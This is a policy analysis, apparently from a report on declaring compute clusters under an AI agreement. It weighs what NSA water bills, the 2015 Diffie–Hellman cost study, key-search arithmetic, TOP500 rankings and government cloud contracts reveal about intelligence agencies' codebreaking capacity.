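| Evaporation removes all the heat, and no water returns | 37 MW |
| The same, after subtracting the 34.5 million gallons returned | 27 MW |
| The national laboratory's ratio of water to power | about 60 MW |
| Meta's ratio of water to power | about 420 MW |

The last result is impossible because it is more than six times the site's published maximum. The other estimates range from 27 to about 60 megawatts, almost the same as the 30 to 65 in the public construction papers of 2009. The water bill would have given a foreign analyst very little information about the site's scale beyond what the NSA had already told Congress.

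Jonathan Koomey, a research fellow at Stanford University, told *Wired* in 2014 that "there are many different ways to cool a data center," in an interview quoted in Techdirt's *Utah State Records Committee Orders City Of Bluffdale To Reveal Data*. He thought nobody could give solid figures for the facility's computing capability without knowing more about it. He was right about newspaper readers, but a foreign intelligence service could learn more. Thousands of people worked on the construction, and any of several contractors could have described the cooling plant. Koomey's objection therefore means that estimating the facility's electricity use from its water use would be difficult for an adversary, but not impossible.

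### From electricity to computing and intelligence

An adversary who learned the exact electricity use would still have to guess what it powered, and work per watt varies enormously between machines. Nvidia's K20, a scientific processor from 2012, could do about 1.2 trillion high-precision calculations a second on 225 watts. The company's H100, also a general-purpose chip but about ten years newer, can do about 34 trillion on 700 watts, or roughly nine times as many per watt. A chip that tests keys for a single cipher would be far more efficient than either at that task but could do nothing else. Servers also draw power while they wait for work, so the same reading could come from a busy hall or from a larger one that was partly idle.

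Sherman's last step, from computing power to the amount of intelligence the agency keeps, is the weakest. Disks would be a better guide than processors. By the evaporation rule, the water used in July 2013 could have carried away about 21 megawatts of heat. If disks had produced all of it, the center would have had room for nearly 8 exabytes, based on the earlier estimate of 2.75 megawatts per exabyte for drives of that period. But the center had not yet opened, and a spinning disk uses nearly the same power whether it is empty or full. An outsider also can't tell from the size of a store whether it contains foreign leaders' telephone calls or several copies of the same web traffic.

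### What changes over time could reveal

The NSA would have a stronger argument if it conceded that the site's capacity was already public. The water records added a month-by-month account of how heavily the agency used the site. In 2014 the NSA would not say whether the center was fully operational, and Bluffdale's mayor said he had no idea, according to FOX 13's *Bluffdale to recycle millions of gallons of water used by NSA* (2014). The water bills gave outsiders independent evidence of whether it was.

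Comparing one period with another also avoids much of the uncertainty about cooling. Suppose the water used in a month is *W* = *kP*, where *P* is the average power and *k* is the number of gallons each megawatt requires. An analyst who doesn't know *k* can't calculate *P*. But if *k* stays the same, then in two different years

*W*₂ / *W*₁ = *P*₂ / *P*₁.

The unknown number cancels, and using the same month in both years also removes most of the effect of the weather. O'Hara had a similar idea when he proposed waiting for the July 2014 figure.

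Water records released later can also be used to estimate the site's growth. City Weekly's *Water Water* (2016) mentions a 2015 Tribune report that the center used 6.6 million gallons in one August. This is close to the July 2013 figure, so the site had probably not grown much since then. In May 2022, a cooler month, it used nearly 13 million gallons. Its average for the year to May 2022 was about 350,000 gallons a day, which by Monroe's rule is about what a full site would use. A reader could reasonably conclude that the NSA installed or switched on a great deal of equipment between 2015 and 2022.

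A foreign government might find that date useful if other evidence, such as a large order for chips, pointed to the same period. People have made a similar argument about year-to-year changes in intelligence spending. But a new data center normally fills up over several years, and "sometime between 2015 and 2022" is too vague to connect with any particular success against a cipher. Monthly figures would narrow the range, and the daily figures Carlisle had asked for might have shown the week in which the agency brought a new machine into service. The comparison also fails if the cooling changes, and by 2022 the NSA was replacing evaporative systems with dry coolers, which use little water.

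### Capacity and use

Capacity is the most that a site can run, and it depends on the substation, the cooling plant and the installed machines. Use is what the site runs at a given time. The highest recorded use gives only a lower limit on capacity, but Sherman's letter treated a measure of use as though it would reveal capacity. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer use from capacity. DatacenterDynamics reported that the NSA was building a pump able to supply 5 million gallons of water a day to a new data center at Fort Meade, and warned that the pump's capacity might not indicate actual consumption. By the evaporation rule, that much water could cool more than 500 megawatts, in a building with less computer floor space than the one in Utah.

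In this case, a declaration of capacity would have revealed very little that the NSA was keeping secret, and a monthly report of use would have revealed more. Others also want to keep such figures private. In 2018, Eagle Mountain agreed with Meta to keep the monthly water use of Meta's campus confidential, although Meta may have been worried more about public criticism than about competitors.

Treaty partners might still want reports of use, because capacity alone can't show whether a codebreaking hall is being used to train a large AI model, which can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks. But a long key search would also produce a steady load, so the reports would raise suspicions without settling them. Negotiators would probably lose little by accepting reports of capacity alone for an intelligence cluster. They should also limit how often a state updates its entry, because monthly revisions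 to the number of installed chips would show when new equipment arrived.

If partners insist on some record of use, they could accept an annual total across several sites. A bill sponsored by Representative Jill Koford for Utah's 2026 legislative session takes this approach to water. Data centers would report their use to the state, which would publish combined figures without identifying individual facilities. This works only if the total covers enough sites to hide each one's use, and a small country might have only one intelligence cluster.

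### After the release

The clearest consequence of the release was political. Marc Roberts, a state legislator who objected to the NSA's surveillance, said he would renew a bill to cut off the center's water. An earlier version had died in the legislature, and the center was still receiving water in 2025. Roberts's campaign may have worried the agency, but embarrassment and a threat to its water supply are different from losing a source of intelligence.

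The later reports by FOX 13, the Standard-Examiner and Grist mention no intelligence loss from the release. This is weak evidence that none occurred. A foreign government that changed its ciphers in response to the water records would have no reason to announce it, and the NSA might not know why the traffic had become unreadable, or would classify the explanation if it did. The agency's own conduct is somewhat better evidence. When asked about its water use in 2022, it gave a precise figure for the amount it had returned, which made it easier to calculate electricity use from water use. It may have decided that the original fear was exaggerated, or it may have seen no point in protecting figures that Bluffdale had already begun to release. The congressional intelligence committees could ask the NSA whether it ever recorded any damage.

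## Estimating codebreaking power from money and machines: the 2015 Diffie–Hellman study

David Sherman's letter to Bluffdale assumed that an outsider could learn about an agency's intelligence from its computing. In 2015, Adrian, Bhargavan and twelve colleagues publicly tried a similar inference in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, using money and machines to estimate what encryption the NSA could break. They estimated the cost of defeating a method that protected much of the internet's traffic, compared it with the NSA's leaked budget and technical documents, and concluded that the agency could plausibly have paid it. Agencies fear this kind of inference, and because the researchers published each step, anyone can see which facts it required.

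### Agreeing on a key in public

Two computers need a shared secret key to encrypt their traffic, and they often have to agree on it over a line that other people can tap. Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, solves this problem with arithmetic.

The two sides, Alice and Bob, start from the same two public numbers, a prime *p* and a second number *g*. Alice picks a secret whole number *a* and sends Bob *g*ᵃ mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *g*ᵃ by *p*. Bob picks a secret whole number *b* and sends Alice *g*ᵇ mod *p*. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power, again mod *p*. Both get *g*ᵃᵇ mod *p*, which is the key.

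Suppose *p* is 23, *g* is 5, Alice's secret is 4 and Bob's is 3. Alice divides 5⁴ = 625 by 23 and sends the remainder, 4. Bob divides 5³ = 125 by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. Alice then works out 10⁴ mod 23 and Bob works out 4³ mod 23, and both get 18.

An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 4 and 10. To get the key, she needs the power to which Bob raised 5 to reach 10, which mathematicians call a discrete logarithm. With a prime of 23, she can try every power in a minute. The primes that mattered in 2015 had 1,024 binary digits, or about 309 decimal digits, and no computer could try every power for a prime that large.

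### One computation for many connections

The eavesdropper has a shortcut because logarithms add. Suppose she has already worked out that 5² leaves a remainder of 2. Bob's number, 10, is 2 × 5, so it must be 5² × 5¹, and his secret is 2 + 1 = 3. Alice's number, 4, is 2 × 2, so her secret is 2 + 2 = 4. With a table of the logarithms of a few small numbers, the eavesdropper can break both messages and any others that use the same prime.

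The number field sieve, the fastest known method for large primes of the usual kind, builds such a table on an enormous scale. The attacker first chooses a polynomial that defines the number system for the calculation, a step that takes little time. The attacker then searches vast ranges of numbers for those with only small factors, which is called sieving. Each one gives an equation that links some of the unknown logarithms. Solving all the equations together, a step called linear algebra, produces the table. Only the last step, the descent, uses anything from an intercepted connection. In this step, the attacker expresses the intercepted number in terms of entries in the table.

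The attacker has to do the expensive computation only once for each prime. If every server had its own prime, each computation would expose only one server's traffic. But generating suitable primes takes some effort, so most programmers copied one from a standard. A 1,024-bit prime called Oakley Group 2, which appeared in a 1998 standard, spread through virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry traffic through an encrypted tunnel, and through SSH, the usual way to log in to a distant computer.

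Adrian and colleagues scanned the internet in the spring of 2015 to see how many servers relied on the same few primes. They estimated that a table for Oakley Group 2 would expose about 66 percent of VPN servers and 26 percent of SSH servers to a passive eavesdropper. A table for the most common prime on web servers would expose 18 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular. Tables for ten primes would raise that share to only 24 percent.

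The team tested the method on 512-bit primes, a holdover from 1990s US export rules that limited the strength of encryption sold abroad. Of the popular websites that still accepted primes this short, 92 percent used one of the same two. The computation took a week for each prime, after which the team could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. They also found a flaw, which they named Logjam, that let an attacker between a browser and a server force the connection down to a 512-bit prime, even when both sides normally used something stronger.

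### The price of a 1,024-bit prime

Nobody had published a computation for an ordinary 1,024-bit prime, so the team extrapolated. The number field sieve's running time grows roughly as

exp[1.923 × (ln *p*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *p*)^(2/3)].

This expression grows by a factor of about 1,220 between 768 and 1,024 bits. The team had estimated 36,500 core-years for a 768-bit prime, where a core-year is one processor core working for a year. Multiplying by 1,220 gives about 45 million core-years, of which they assigned 10 million to sieving and 35 million to linear algebra. The constant 1.923 is exact only in the limit of infinitely large primes, and the formula can be badly off at real sizes.

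To convert core-years into dollars, the researchers considered special-purpose chips. Three million sieving chips at about $2 each, plus $2 million for design, would finish the sieving in a year for $8 million. Linear algebra was harder to price. Titan, then the most powerful American supercomputer, had 300,000 processor cores and cost $94 million. It would have needed 117 years, so enough Titans to finish in one year would cost $11 billion. Engineers had estimated that custom chips could do the similar linear algebra in factoring at one-eightieth of the cost, so the researchers guessed that custom hardware for this step would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

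In 2016 another group completed a 768-bit discrete logarithm in about 5,000 core-years, a seventh of what the 2015 study had predicted, mainly because of better mathematics and software. In a revised *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) therefore lowered their 1,024-bit estimates to about 6 million core-years of computation and roughly $13 million for the special hardware. They warned that estimates of this kind are often wrong by a factor of ten.

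In December 2019 a French and American team announced a discrete logarithm for a 795-bit prime after about 3,100 core-years, less work than the smaller 768-bit prime had taken three years earlier. The formula multiplies that by about 540 for a 1,024-bit prime, which gives 1.7 million core-years. No one seems to have published such a computation for an ordinary 1,024-bit prime. In 2016 some of the same researchers broke a 1,024-bit prime in which they had deliberately hidden a weakness, taking about two months on academic machines.

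A register would describe a site in megawatts or chips, so it helps to convert the estimates to those units. The conversion assumes 128-core servers that each draw about a kilowatt, and it ignores time the machines spend waiting for each other.

| Basis of the estimate | Core-years | Servers to finish in one year | Electric power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adrian and colleagues, 2015 | 45 million | 350,000 | 350 MW |
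| Adrian and colleagues, 2019 | 6 million | 47,000 | 47 MW |
| Scaled from the 795-bit record | 1.7 million | 13,000 | 13 MW |

The Utah site's planned maximum power is 65 megawatts. By the 2015 estimate, the NSA would have needed five such sites full of ordinary servers. By the 2019 estimate, one site would be enough, and by the estimate on the last line, a fifth of one. So the same site is too small under the first estimate and large enough under the other two. A foreign analyst who knew its exact size in 2015 would still have relied on a mathematical estimate that turned out to be off by a large factor.

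### From a price to the NSA

A leaked budget request for 2013 included increases of about $100 million for each of two codebreaking programs, to $247 million and $360 million, within an annual signals-intelligence budget of more than $10 billion. The request gave priority to "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities". A machine costing a few hundred million dollars would fit within such a program's budget. Two of the team, Alex Halderman and Nadia Heninger, made this argument for a wider audience in *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?* (2015), on Freedom to Tinker. They suggested that such a codebreaking effort might be the largest computing feat, relative to the technology of its day, since the attack on Enigma.

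The later fall in price to $13 million makes it more likely that the NSA built such a machine, but it also makes the budget much weaker evidence that it did. A machine costing hundreds of millions of dollars would be noticeable in an agency's accounts, and few governments could buy one. A $13 million machine would be too small an expense to notice in either program's budget, and most large intelligence services could afford it.

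Leaked technical documents, published by *Der Spiegel* in December 2014, gave the case stronger support. Adrian and colleagues used them to reconstruct how the NSA decrypted VPN traffic. A collection system picked out connections of interest and sent the opening exchange between the two ends to the agency's codebreakers. Computers at NSA headquarters and at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee worked out the key while the system held the encrypted traffic in a buffer for up to 15 minutes.

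The NSA went to great trouble to capture both halves of the opening exchange, even when they traveled by different routes. An attacker needs both halves to break Diffie–Hellman, but would not need them to exploit a weakness in the cipher that encrypts the traffic afterward. A leaked NSA slide deck lists the complete paired exchange among the things an analyst needs, along with the "pre-shared key", a password that many VPNs use to identify the two ends.

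One number in the documents fits less comfortably. The NSA aimed to recover 100,000 VPN keys an hour. The team put the descent for a single 1,024-bit connection at about 30 core-days, so doing that many separately would keep

100,000 × 30 × 24 = 72 million cores

busy all the time. Even allowing that one exchange can yield several keys, and that sieving chips could speed up the descent, this is a lot. The NSA may have had very good special hardware, or got many of its keys some other way. The same figures show where the size of a cluster would matter. Titan's 300,000 cores could have broken 10,000 connections a day once the table existed. A cluster ten times the size could break 100,000, so its size sets a limit on how many targets the agency can follow, but not on which prime it has broken.

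### What a register would have supplied

Set beside a treaty declaration, the inputs to the study look like this.

| Input | Where the team got it | Would a declaration contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which primes people use | Their own internet scans | No |
| Work needed to break one | Published mathematics and their own tests | No |
| Price of special chips | Academic chip designs | No |
| Money available | Leaked budget | No |
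| How intercepts reach the codebreakers | Leaked documents | No |
| Where the codebreaking computers are | Leaked documents | Yes |
| How big those computers are | They did not have it | Yes |

The team estimated the NSA's codebreaking power without knowing the size of any NSA cluster. They used the Titan supercomputer only as a guide to price. They mentioned where the computers were located, but their argument did not depend on it.

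A declaration would have helped most if it had shown that the attack was impossible. If it had shown that every NSA site was far too small, the hypothesis would have been less plausible. But with special chips at a few dollars each, the attack might not have needed a large site. A register that listed only AI chips would also have missed machines built from these special chips.

### Doubts

Two of the researchers, Halderman and Heninger, admitted on Freedom to Tinker that they could not show for certain that the NSA was doing this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also saw "no definitive proof" but called the interpretation plausible.

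Peter Gutmann, a cryptographer at the University of Auckland, thought it unlikely that the NSA was breaking Diffie–Hellman. In *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?*, a reply on a cryptography mailing list, Gutmann (2015) pointed out that wherever the leaked documents described a specific success, they mentioned stolen keys or sabotaged hardware. He added that most web encryption a few years earlier had used a different key exchange, RSA, so an official who asked for hundreds of millions to break Diffie–Hellman "wouldn't have got you very far". This is a good objection for the web but a weaker one for VPNs, which did depend on Diffie–Hellman.

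He also argued that if the attack needed the VPN's password, Diffie–Hellman was irrelevant. That seems too strong, because in the older VPN protocol the traffic key depends on both the password and the Diffie–Hellman secret. Someone with only the password can impersonate one end but can't read traffic by listening.

His general suspicion got some support the next year, when hackers released stolen NSA tools. According to researchers quoted by CIO Dive, one tool could remotely extract keys from a widely used Cisco VPN device without a supercomputer. But the NSA could easily have been able to both hack devices and break Diffie–Hellman. The documents describe hacked VPN devices as a separate route that did not require the opening exchange, so hacking does not explain the elaborate system for collecting those exchanges. The most natural explanation is still that the NSA was breaking Diffie–Hellman.

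Other critics accepted that the attack was possible but disputed the estimate of how much it would expose. Paul Wouters, a developer of the open-source VPN program Libreswan, called the 66 percent figure "surely very wrong" in nohats.ca's *66% of VPN's are not in fact broken*. About 80,000 VPN servers had answered the scan, but only 44 percent accepted any of its offers, and the team excluded the rest from its percentages. Wouters said well-configured servers would be among those excluded. If all the excluded servers used stronger primes, the exposed share would fall to 66 percent of 44 percent, or about 29 percent. Some of the servers that accepted an offer might also accept a weak prime from an unidentified client but refuse it after identifying the client.

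Halderman told Threatpost that the team would take new measurements, but he doubted anyone disputed that a very large number of VPNs were affected. A colleague conceded that the scan could not assess servers that required special extensions, but said Wouters had misunderstood other parts of the method.

Eyal Ronen and Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, reported their own scan in a comment on nohats.ca. Diffie–Hellman secured 18.7 percent of the encrypted sites in the top million, but only 4.5 percent of the top thousand and 2 percent of the top hundred. They concluded that an agency able to break every Diffie–Hellman prime on the web would still read only a few percent of the connections it cared about. Neither dispute was about the size of a computer, and the team may have been right about the NSA's ability to break Diffie–Hellman but overestimated how much it could read as a result.

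### Who changed their software

Companies acted quickly on the study's findings, which is the important point for the secrecy argument. According to Adrian and colleagues, Internet Explorer, Chrome, Firefox and Opera all accepted 512-bit primes before the study, and Safari accepted primes as short as 16 bits. After the team privately warned the companies, the makers of Internet Explorer, Chrome and Firefox began raising the minimum to 1,024 bits, and the team expected Safari to follow. Akamai, which delivers web pages for many large sites, dropped the old export ciphers. Adrian and colleagues reported in their revision that Chrome had stopped using this kind of Diffie–Hellman entirely by 2019.

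This supports the agencies' claim that a published inference can close off a source. But browsers first responded by requiring 1,024 bits, the length the NSA was suspected of breaking, because they were reacting to the 512-bit attack that the team had carried out. They responded more slowly to the inference about the NSA, partly because so many legitimate servers still preferred 1,024-bit primes that browsers could not drop them at once. The US standards agency had also recommended moving off 1,024 bits since 2010, five years before anyone published this argument about the NSA, so an adversary who followed that advice would have been safe without knowing anything about the NSA's computers.

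The Data Encryption Standard (DES) had a similar history. In 1977 Diffie and Hellman argued that a $20 million machine could break the cipher by trying every key. Its million chips would each test a million keys a second, covering all 2⁵⁶ keys in about 20 hours. The National Bureau of Standards, which had issued the cipher, disputed the estimate, and DES stayed in official use.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine to crack DES for less than $250,000. Its 1,856 custom chips tested about 90 billion keys a second, and it found the key to a public challenge in 56 hours. The next year the government told its agencies to use a strengthened version of DES in new systems. Officials acted because of the working machine, although the estimate had been public for 21 years when it was built.

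Neither episode proves that inferences from a computing cluster's size alone would be harmless. A government that thinks an enemy is reading its messages does not need a demonstration before it changes its ciphers, and its codemakers may be more cautious than browser companies. But both groups of outsiders worked from the cipher's weakness and the price of hardware, without using any figure for the NSA's own computing.

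### Fifty thousand chips against a key

Key search is the simplest example of what an adversary can learn from a chip count. If an agency had 50,000 chips, roughly the most that the Utah site could power, and each tested 10¹¹ keys a second, together they would test 5 × 10¹⁵ keys a second. The assumed rate per chip is about the right order of magnitude for a fast graphics processor attacking a simple cipher such as DES, and is slightly faster than the whole 1998 machine. Trying every key of *n* bits would then take 2ⁿ / (5 × 10¹⁵) seconds.

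| Key length | All keys, 50,000 chips | All keys, 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 14 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 64 bits | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| 80 bits | 8 years | 9 months |
| 96 bits | 500,000 years | 50,000 years |
| 128 bits | 2 × 10¹⁵ years | 2 × 10¹⁴ years |

On average, a search finds the right key after trying half of the possible keys. Ten times as many chips can search keys only 3.3 bits longer in the same time, since 2^3.3 is about 10. In one year the smaller cluster can try every 77-bit key and the larger one every 80-bit key. An adversary using 128-bit keys would learn nothing useful from either cluster's chip count, and one still using DES should have replaced it decades ago.

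The count is informative for a narrow range of key lengths, about 70 to 82 bits, where the larger cluster shortens a search from decades to a few years, or from months to weeks. Few modern ciphers use keys of this length, though Skipjack, which the NSA designed for American telephones in the 1990s, had an 80-bit key.

Passwords are a more current example, and some VPNs relied on them. A random 12-character password drawn from the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard has about 5 × 10²³ possibilities. If the system allowed guesses at the assumed rate, the smaller cluster would need around 3.4 years to try them all, and the larger one about four months. Adding half a character to the password's length would offset ten times the hardware. A user who learned of the larger cluster could add two characters and be far safer than before.

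Diffie–Hellman is similarly on the edge of being breakable with primes of around 1,024 bits. The team estimated that the computation for a 2,048-bit prime would be about a billion times harder, beyond any feasible cluster, declared or secret. An adversary can learn something from a cluster's size when a cipher is close to breakable, but the usual advice to anyone using such a cipher is to move to a longer key, whatever computers the other side has.

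### The kind of chip and the wiring between them

A key search splits into pieces that never need to communicate, so it can run on any collection of chips, even with slow cables and hardly any memory. Sieving is nearly as easy to divide. Linear algebra is harder to divide because the machines repeatedly multiply a huge table of numbers by a long list and have to exchange results after each round.

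In the team's own 512-bit experiment, sieving used idle time on 2,000 to 3,000 cores and finished in 15 hours. The linear algebra needed only about three times as much total work as the sieving, but it took 120 hours on one cluster of 36 machines. For a 1,024-bit prime, the revised estimate involves a list of roughly 800 million numbers of up to 1,024 bits each, which fills about 100 gigabytes.

A codemaker would therefore learn more from a declaration that gave memory and network speed than from one that gave only a total. Fifty thousand loosely connected chips suggest key search, sieving, or ordinary office work such as transcription. Several thousand machines with large memories and a very fast network could handle the linear algebra, and a government that learned a codebreaking agency had them might reasonably retire its last 1,024-bit systems sooner. The inference would be uncertain,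 because the same equipment also suits weather models and AI training. Software improvements add to the uncertainty. By 2017 a newer version of the team's program could do the same 512-bit linear algebra on the same hardware in 9,000 core-hours instead of 60,000, and no register would have shown the change.

The parties to an AI agreement need to know whether chips are networked closely enough to train a model. Negotiators could ask only whether the network speed meets a fixed threshold, and leave memory out of the declaration.

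Special-purpose codebreaking chips are the most revealing equipment an agency can own. A sieving chip is good for little besides sieving, so anyone who learned of an order for three million of them could almost identify the target. These chips are also the equipment that least needs counting under an AI agreement, because H100-equivalents measure the arithmetic that AI models use, and a chip that can only test DES keys scores zero. Treaty partners would lose nothing by leaving such chips off the register, provided they could be confident the chips were what the agency said.

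If technical load were recorded, partners might credit the agency with a large AI cluster it doesn't have, because a figure in megawatts doesn't distinguish codebreaking chips from AI chips. To correct them, the agency would have to reveal what kind of chips are in the hall, the detail it has the best reason to keep secret.

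## Intelligence computers in public rankings, contracts and company announcements

The 2015 team estimated the cost of attacking 1,024-bit primes without knowing the size of any NSA computer, although the measured speed of one had been public since 1993. Since 1993, rankings, contracts and company announcements have several times revealed something about the size of intelligence agencies' computers, though no treaty required it.

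### The NSA's Connection Machine

Academic researchers publish the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, twice a year. The first list, in June 1993, ranked an NSA machine fourth. According to TOP500, this CM-5 Connection Machine had 512 processors and a measured speed of 30.4 gigaflops, or 30.4 billion calculations a second. TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993* records that the fastest machine, another CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had 1,024 processors and reached 59.7 gigaflops. Anyone who read the list therefore knew that the NSA owned a computer about half as fast as the fastest one known.

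Dongarra, Meuer and Strohmaier (1993), in *TOP500 Supercomputer Sites*, ranked the machines by their best result on Linpack, a test in which a computer solves *n* linear equations with *n* unknowns. This takes about ⅔*n*³ calculations, and dividing that number by the running time gives the speed. Testers choose the *n* that gives the best result, usually a very large one, because the processors then spend more of their time calculating and less of it passing data to each other. The CM-5's best result came at *n* = 36,864, so the run took

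⅔ × 36,864³ ÷ 30.4 billion per second ≈ 1,100 seconds,

or about 18 minutes. The equations have *n*² coefficients of 8 bytes each, which fill about 11 gigabytes, so a careful reader could also work out a minimum for the machine's memory. The figures may have come from the manufacturer's own tests of the same model, in which case the NSA revealed only which model it had bought.

Linpack uses 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, whereas codebreaking mostly manipulates whole numbers and single bits. If each of the CM-5's 32 MHz processors had tested one DES key every hundred clock cycles, an optimistic rate for the software of the time, the whole machine would have tested about 160 million keys a second and taken 14 years to try them all. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's 1998 machine tested keys more than 500 times faster, though it would have had no Linpack score. If the NSA had secretly built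 such a machine, a foreign codemaker who judged the agency by its TOP500 rank would have badly underestimated the danger to DES.

TOP500's *National Security Agency* lists seven machines that the agency had on the rankings between June 1993 and June 1998. The number on each list rose from two to six, stayed at six for three lists and then mostly declined, reaching one in November 1997. Despite this decline, the agency almost certainly kept using supercomputers in the late 1990s and was only ceasing to appear on the list.

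The NSA probably retired its CM-5. The machine ranked 83rd in June 1997, but by November the agency's only entry was 317th. The CM-5 was more than twice as fast as any of the agency's other listed machines had ever been, so it would still have ranked well above 317th. Newer machines had therefore not pushed it off the list. The NSA's museum near Fort Meade displays a CM-5, called FROSTBURG, that ran until 1997. The agency's last entry fell to 491st in June 1998 and was missing from the next list. Neither the agency nor the compilers seem to have explained why no newer machine replaced it.

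### A Swedish government agency in fifth place

In November 2007 a new Swedish cluster entered the TOP500 list in fifth place, at 102.8 teraflops (trillion calculations a second). TOP500's *November 2007* (2007) lists its owner only as a government agency, although it names the American nuclear weapons laboratories in first and sixth place. Outsiders have generally taken the owner to be the National Defence Radio Establishment (FRA), Sweden's signals-intelligence agency, but HP, which built the cluster, did not name the owner.

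The guess is reasonable, and it is a small example of the mosaic argument. Few Swedish agencies could use one of the five fastest computers in the world, and a weather service or a research council would have had no reason to hide its name, so the anonymity was a clue. Leaving the owner's name off a register would therefore protect an agency better in a large country than in a small one.

The listed speed was also too low. According to HP's press release, carried by Al Bawaba as *HP Places Two Systems in Top Five of TOP500 Supercomputer List* (2008), the cluster had 2,128 servers and a theoretical peak of 182 teraflops, but only 1,716 of the servers were used in the test. If the other 412 had performed equally well, the result would have been about 127 teraflops, level with the machine in third place. Leaving them out broke no rule, because the TOP500 ranks systems by measured performance,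 not by the amount of equipment. A treaty partner who relied on the ranking would have missed a fifth of the cluster, though a foreign intelligence service could have corrected the figure from HP's publicity.

An earlier Swedish entry may show a trend. TOP500's *Defense* describes a classified site in Stockholm whose 896-processor Sun cluster ranked 44th in November 2000 at 420 gigaflops. Nobody has established that the same agency owned both clusters, but if it did, its listed speed rose about 245 times in seven years. Ordinary progress in computers explains most of that increase but not the rise from 44th place to fifth, and an analyst might have asked what the agency was preparing for.

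In June 2008 the Swedish parliament passed a law that let FRA, the signals-intelligence agency that may have owned the cluster, search communications crossing the border by cable. Foreign governments could learn from the law which of their traffic was exposed and act on that, whereas the cluster's speed showed at most that Sweden was serious about the searches.

The Swedish cluster had fallen to 68th place by November 2010, according to TOP500's *Cluster Platform 3000 BL460c, Xeon 53xx 2.66GHz, Infiniband*, and then disappeared from the list. It can't have sunk from 68th to below 500th in six months, so the agency had either retired it or withdrawn it from the ranking. One server with eight H100s now has a higher peak speed, by the same 64-bit measure, than the whole cluster had. Exact figures for a machine soon become harmless to publish, but by then they are also of little use to treaty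 partners.

### What the technical details show

Other entries on the same list give no recognizable owner but still describe the hardware. The table compares three of these TOP500 entries with the CM-5 and the Swedish cluster. The "ratio" column is the measured Linpack speed divided by the theoretical peak.

| Owner as listed | Rank | Processor cores | Measured speed | Ratio | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
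| National Security Agency | 4 (June 1993) | 512 | 0.03 teraflops | 46% | Thinking Machines' own |
| Government Agency, Sweden | 5 (November 2007) | 13,728 | 102.8 teraflops | 70% | InfiniBand |
| Government Classified | 202 (November 2007) | 1,248 | 8.97 teraflops | 60% | Gigabit Ethernet |
| Classified | 309 (November 2007) | 1,408 | 7.78 teraflops | 59% | Gigabit Ethernet |
| Government Classified | 462 (November 2007) | 944 | 6.12 teraflops | 61% | Gigabit Ethernet |

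For machines of the same generation, the ratio of measured to theoretical speed indicates how well the processors work together. The Swedish cluster had InfiniBand, a fast network used in scientific computing, and reached 70 percent of its theoretical speed. The three smaller clusters had ordinary office networks and reached about 60 percent. Key search would not have needed the faster network, so the Swedish owner may have had problems that require processors to exchange data often, such as the linear algebra in the Diffie–Hellman attack. Weather forecasters and aircraft designers have such problems too, but a codemaker who already suspected that FRA owned the cluster could discount those explanations.

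The anonymous entries describe the hardware without naming its owner. Parties to an AI agreement would need to know which state is responsible for a cluster and how much AI computing it can do, but not which Intel processor it uses.

### Contracts

A contract can show outsiders how much an agency pays for computing, but not how fast the machines are. In 2021 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) announced that the NSA would pay it about $2 billion over ten years for high-performance computing. HPE would supply the machines as a service and manage them in a commercial data center.

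The contract averages $200 million a year, enough to buy two machines at Titan's price of $94 million. But the contract also covers staff, power, maintenance and profit, so $200 million is only an upper limit on average annual hardware spending. The figure is also little evidence about the agency's ability to break ciphers, because the special hardware for attacking a 1,024-bit prime would cost roughly $13 million, less than one month of the contract, and the agency's leaked budget had already shown that it could afford that.

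The NSA's cloud contract with Amazon became public through a bid protest. Microsoft lost the competition in 2021 and protested to the Government Accountability Office, which reviews complaints about federal contracts. Trade publications then reported the award, which they valued at up to $10 billion. That figure is a ceiling on orders, and the agency may spend far less. An agency that buys from competing companies gives up some control over what becomes public, because a losing bidder with billions of dollars at stake will use the complaints process.

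Agencies also seek out suppliers. In *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, Collins (2026) reports that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has set up an Office of Corporate Partnerships and held talks with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. A supplier can't design a cluster without knowing what the customer wants to run, so each partnership increases the number of engineers and salespeople who know something about the cluster's size.

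### One total for many agencies

On 24 November 2025, Amazon said it would spend up to $50 billion on computing for US government customers, with construction to begin in 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities*, 2025). According to Amazon, the money would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across three groups of data centers: Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud, which handles sensitive but unclassified work. The company says it serves more than 11,000 government agencies.

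At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, 1.3 gigawatts could run about a million of them, twenty times the maximum for the Utah site. The number would be somewhat lower if the 1.3 gigawatts includes cooling, which Amazon did not specify. The planned $50 billion comes to about $50,000 per H100, roughly the price of an installed chip with its share of a server and a building, so it probably covers the chips as well as the halls.

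Amazon pooled the three groups in one figure, so the published total is

*T* = *x*(Top Secret) + *x*(Secret) + *x*(GovCloud) ≈ 1.3 gigawatts,

and any split that adds up to 1.3 is possible. The Top Secret part could be 100 megawatts or a thousand. Even if an outsider learned that part, several intelligence agencies would share it, and a cloud customer can rent a great deal of computing for a month and then give it back. An NSA office might use 5 percent of the Top Secret capacity on average and half of it during an emergency. "The size of the NSA's cluster" is then no longer a fixed quantity, although each building still has one.

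A combined total doesn't hide the size of one part if outsiders can learn the sizes of the others. Data centers need permits, substations and water, and local officials publish records about all three. If those records showed that GovCloud was getting 900 megawatts and Secret 200, outsiders could subtract both from the 1,300-megawatt total and learn that Top Secret was getting 200. If Amazon updated the total after each new building, they could also work out that building's size by subtracting the old total from the new one.

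Amazon also publishes the names of its classified regions, including Top Secret-East, which it opened in 2014, and Top Secret-West. The names show roughly which half of the country each region is in, and nobody seems to regard this as a breach of secrecy. An agreement that recorded a region instead of an address would reveal about as much.

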